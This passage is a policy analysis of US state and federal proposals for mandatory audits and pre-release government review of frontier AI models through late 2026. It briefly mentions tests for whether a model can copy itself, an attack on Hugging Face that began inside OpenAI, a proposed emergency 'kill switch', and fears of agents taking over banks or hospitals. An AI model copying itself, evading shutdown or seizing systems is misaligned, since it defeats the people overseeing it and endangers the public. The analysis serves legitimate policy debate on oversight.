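Legislators have had less voluntary practice to build on when trying to require outside audits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers hire an auditor every year from 2026. An early version of SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The final law requires developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an audit. The initial version of SB 813, another California bill, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

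Illinois made outside audits mandatory in its frontier AI law, SB 315. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that it would have given CAISI, which Congress has never formally authorised, a statutory basis and up to $100 million a year. That is ten times CAISI's current allocation.

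Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced the part about frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act. Under the text from Representative Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), government-licensed outside organisations would assess the adequacy of a very large developer's "frontier AI framework", the same term SB 53 uses. The licensing requirement means a developer could not hire whichever firm it liked. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

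Congress can require an audit before anyone knows how to do one well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the federal proposal relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. By contrast, about a dozen companies had already published safety frameworks when California required them. The embedded evaluations that began in late 2026 could help develop audit methods by showing which records an auditor needs and how long the work takes.

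State legislators have also gone back to voluntary agreements after passing laws. Around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois acts asked leading companies for an independently verified pact to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Their laws regulate how developers manage and report risks but don't limit the pace of development.

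### The accord and the blocked bill

The best-known evidence that promises can replace law is a bill that was blocked in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected.

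Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms the objection and describes the bill. A new board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner had proposed a different review in July, with access for the NSA at least 21 days before release and fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

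The timing alone proves little, because Cruz objected before the White House released the accord, and his reported reasons did not mention it. He argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. That morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, had reported that negotiations were already stuck over a separate bill that Cruz was working on with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

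Another bill had failed without any accord to replace it. On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring developers to install an emergency "kill switch". Fellow Republican Senator Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Unanimous consent is a poor test of support because one senator can block a bill that the other 99 favour.

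House Speaker Mike Johnson's behaviour is better evidence that informal arrangements take the place of law. After meeting the executives on 29 September, he did not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. The accord gave him an alternative to legislation, but he had already said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, so the accord probably made his position easier to defend without changing it.

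The companies' promises did not end the campaign for a law either. On 16 September, four days after Amodei and Altman pledged to admit embedded evaluators, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups called the new commitments a step forward but objected that the companies decide how far those commitments extend. The groups asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. In the terms of the economists' model, the summer's incidents had lowered the cost of organising, and the companies had not offered enough to offset this.

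The accord itself, however, allows for later legislation, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". If companies hire auditors and their boards act on the findings, Congress will have a working practice to base a law on.

### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would turn pre-release review into a legal duty. Gottheimer had announced the bill in September. According to MeriTalk, it would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

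The bill resembles the voluntary framework under the June order, but differs at nearly every step.

| Step | June 2026 order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a review | The developer may offer its model | The developer must submit a covered model, and do so again after substantial modifications |
| Setting the rules | Agencies wrote a framework that the White House has not published | The Commerce Department would issue regulations |
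| Handing over material | Access to the model | Access to the model, plus information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment |
| Testing | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days |
| Acting on a finding | The developer decides | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment |
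| If the government is late | The developer can keep its launch date | The developer may deploy the model |

The hypothetical developer described earlier submits its model on 1 March 2027, learns on 20 March that the model has a dangerous hacking ability, and plans a public launch on 28 April. The June order would let it launch on schedule. Under the bill, the NSA could recommend a safeguard, and the developer would generally have to add it before launching, even if that delayed the launch into May.

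If the NSA instead extended its review and had not finished by 30 April, the developer could release the model. This rule protects companies from an agency that delays a launch by doing nothing, but a model could reach the public unreviewed because the NSA had too few staff or received several models at once. Similarly, under American merger review, companies can usually complete a deal if the waiting period ends without a challenge. A new medicine, by contrast, needs the regulator's approval however long that takes.

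In its regulations, the Commerce Department would have to decide whether giving a model to trusted partners counts as deployment, since developers now often do this weeks before the public launch. It would also have to define a substantial modification, because companies adjust their models constantly and could not wait a month after every change.

### Should the review be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory review argue that companies have the wrong incentives to judge their own models. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's September bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies preparing for enormous share sales would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their valuations. A legal duty would also apply to the company least willing to cooperate, which a voluntary scheme cannot compel. In June 2026 the White House could only ask Meta to sign a testing agreement, and in September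 Anthropic released a model without giving it to UK AISI.

In a Reuters interview carried by The Straits Times as *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner dismissed talk of human extinction but worried that swarms of agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. His main argument is about timing, and he criticised the Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar bill for concentrating on reports after an incident. Gottheimer adds that private evaluators lack the security clearances and capacity to replace a government review.

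A published law could also be fairer to companies than current arrangements. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable interventions and opaque standards (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Anthropic had learned of the export restrictions it faced on the day they took effect. Under Gottheimer's bill, it would at least have known the government's deadline for objecting.

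Some Republican opponents distrust any large federal role, and others fear that delays would help China. Cruz's concern about concentrated power deserves more attention than it got on 29 September. Officials with the legal power to hold back a model could use it against a company they disliked, and the same administration has punished Anthropic over its limits on military use. That is a good argument for published criteria and quick court appeals, but not for informal requests, which have neither.

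Delay can also reduce safety. Security teams lost a useful tool when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline, and a 60-day review of a model that helps defenders could leave known flaws unrepaired for longer. Such a delay would be justified only if the testers were good at finding dangers. UK AISI and CAISI have shown that they can find weak safeguards when they have enough time and access, but neither has shown that it can reliably predict how an agent will behave in the real world.

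A review tied to release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the attack began inside OpenAI. Mandatory review seems most justified for capabilities testers already know how to measure, such as finding software flaws or helping with a biological weapon. Dangerous behaviour inside companies needs other rules, such as the incident reports and audits in the FRONTIER Act.

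### A binding duty that lasted less than a year

A binding duty may not last. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an order that required developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

Companies had to report their plans for training models, how they secured that training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, including whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. It also covered very large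 computing clusters.

The order required disclosure but did not let officials block a release. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies still had no common standard for the tests when the duty was about to take effect in January 2024. In September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, just under 12 months after the duty took effect.

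CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the same change of government because CAISI and the companies still had their own reasons to work together. A statute would have been much harder to remove than the order, because Congress would have had to pass another statute to repeal it.

State statutes have a different weakness, since Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The draft Great American AI Act revived the idea as a three-year ban on state laws about developing frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that such a ban could take effect long before the federal tests and assessors were ready, leaving neither state nor federal oversight in the meantime. Companies would then return to voluntary promises after several years of legal duties.

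### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when the new one takes office in January 2027 will lapse, so Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs.

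Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when a serious incident occurs.

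It is less clear who will lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders reportedly oppose one because it would take business from their committees. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

Democrats will also need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the party has. President Trump, who called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September, could veto whatever passes. If every member voted, an override would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill like Gottheimer's, with a Republican co-sponsor and a limit on how long officials can delay a launch, probably has a better chance than a broad licensing law.

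The states may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and any of the six could pass a law like California's or New York's unless Congress blocks such laws first.
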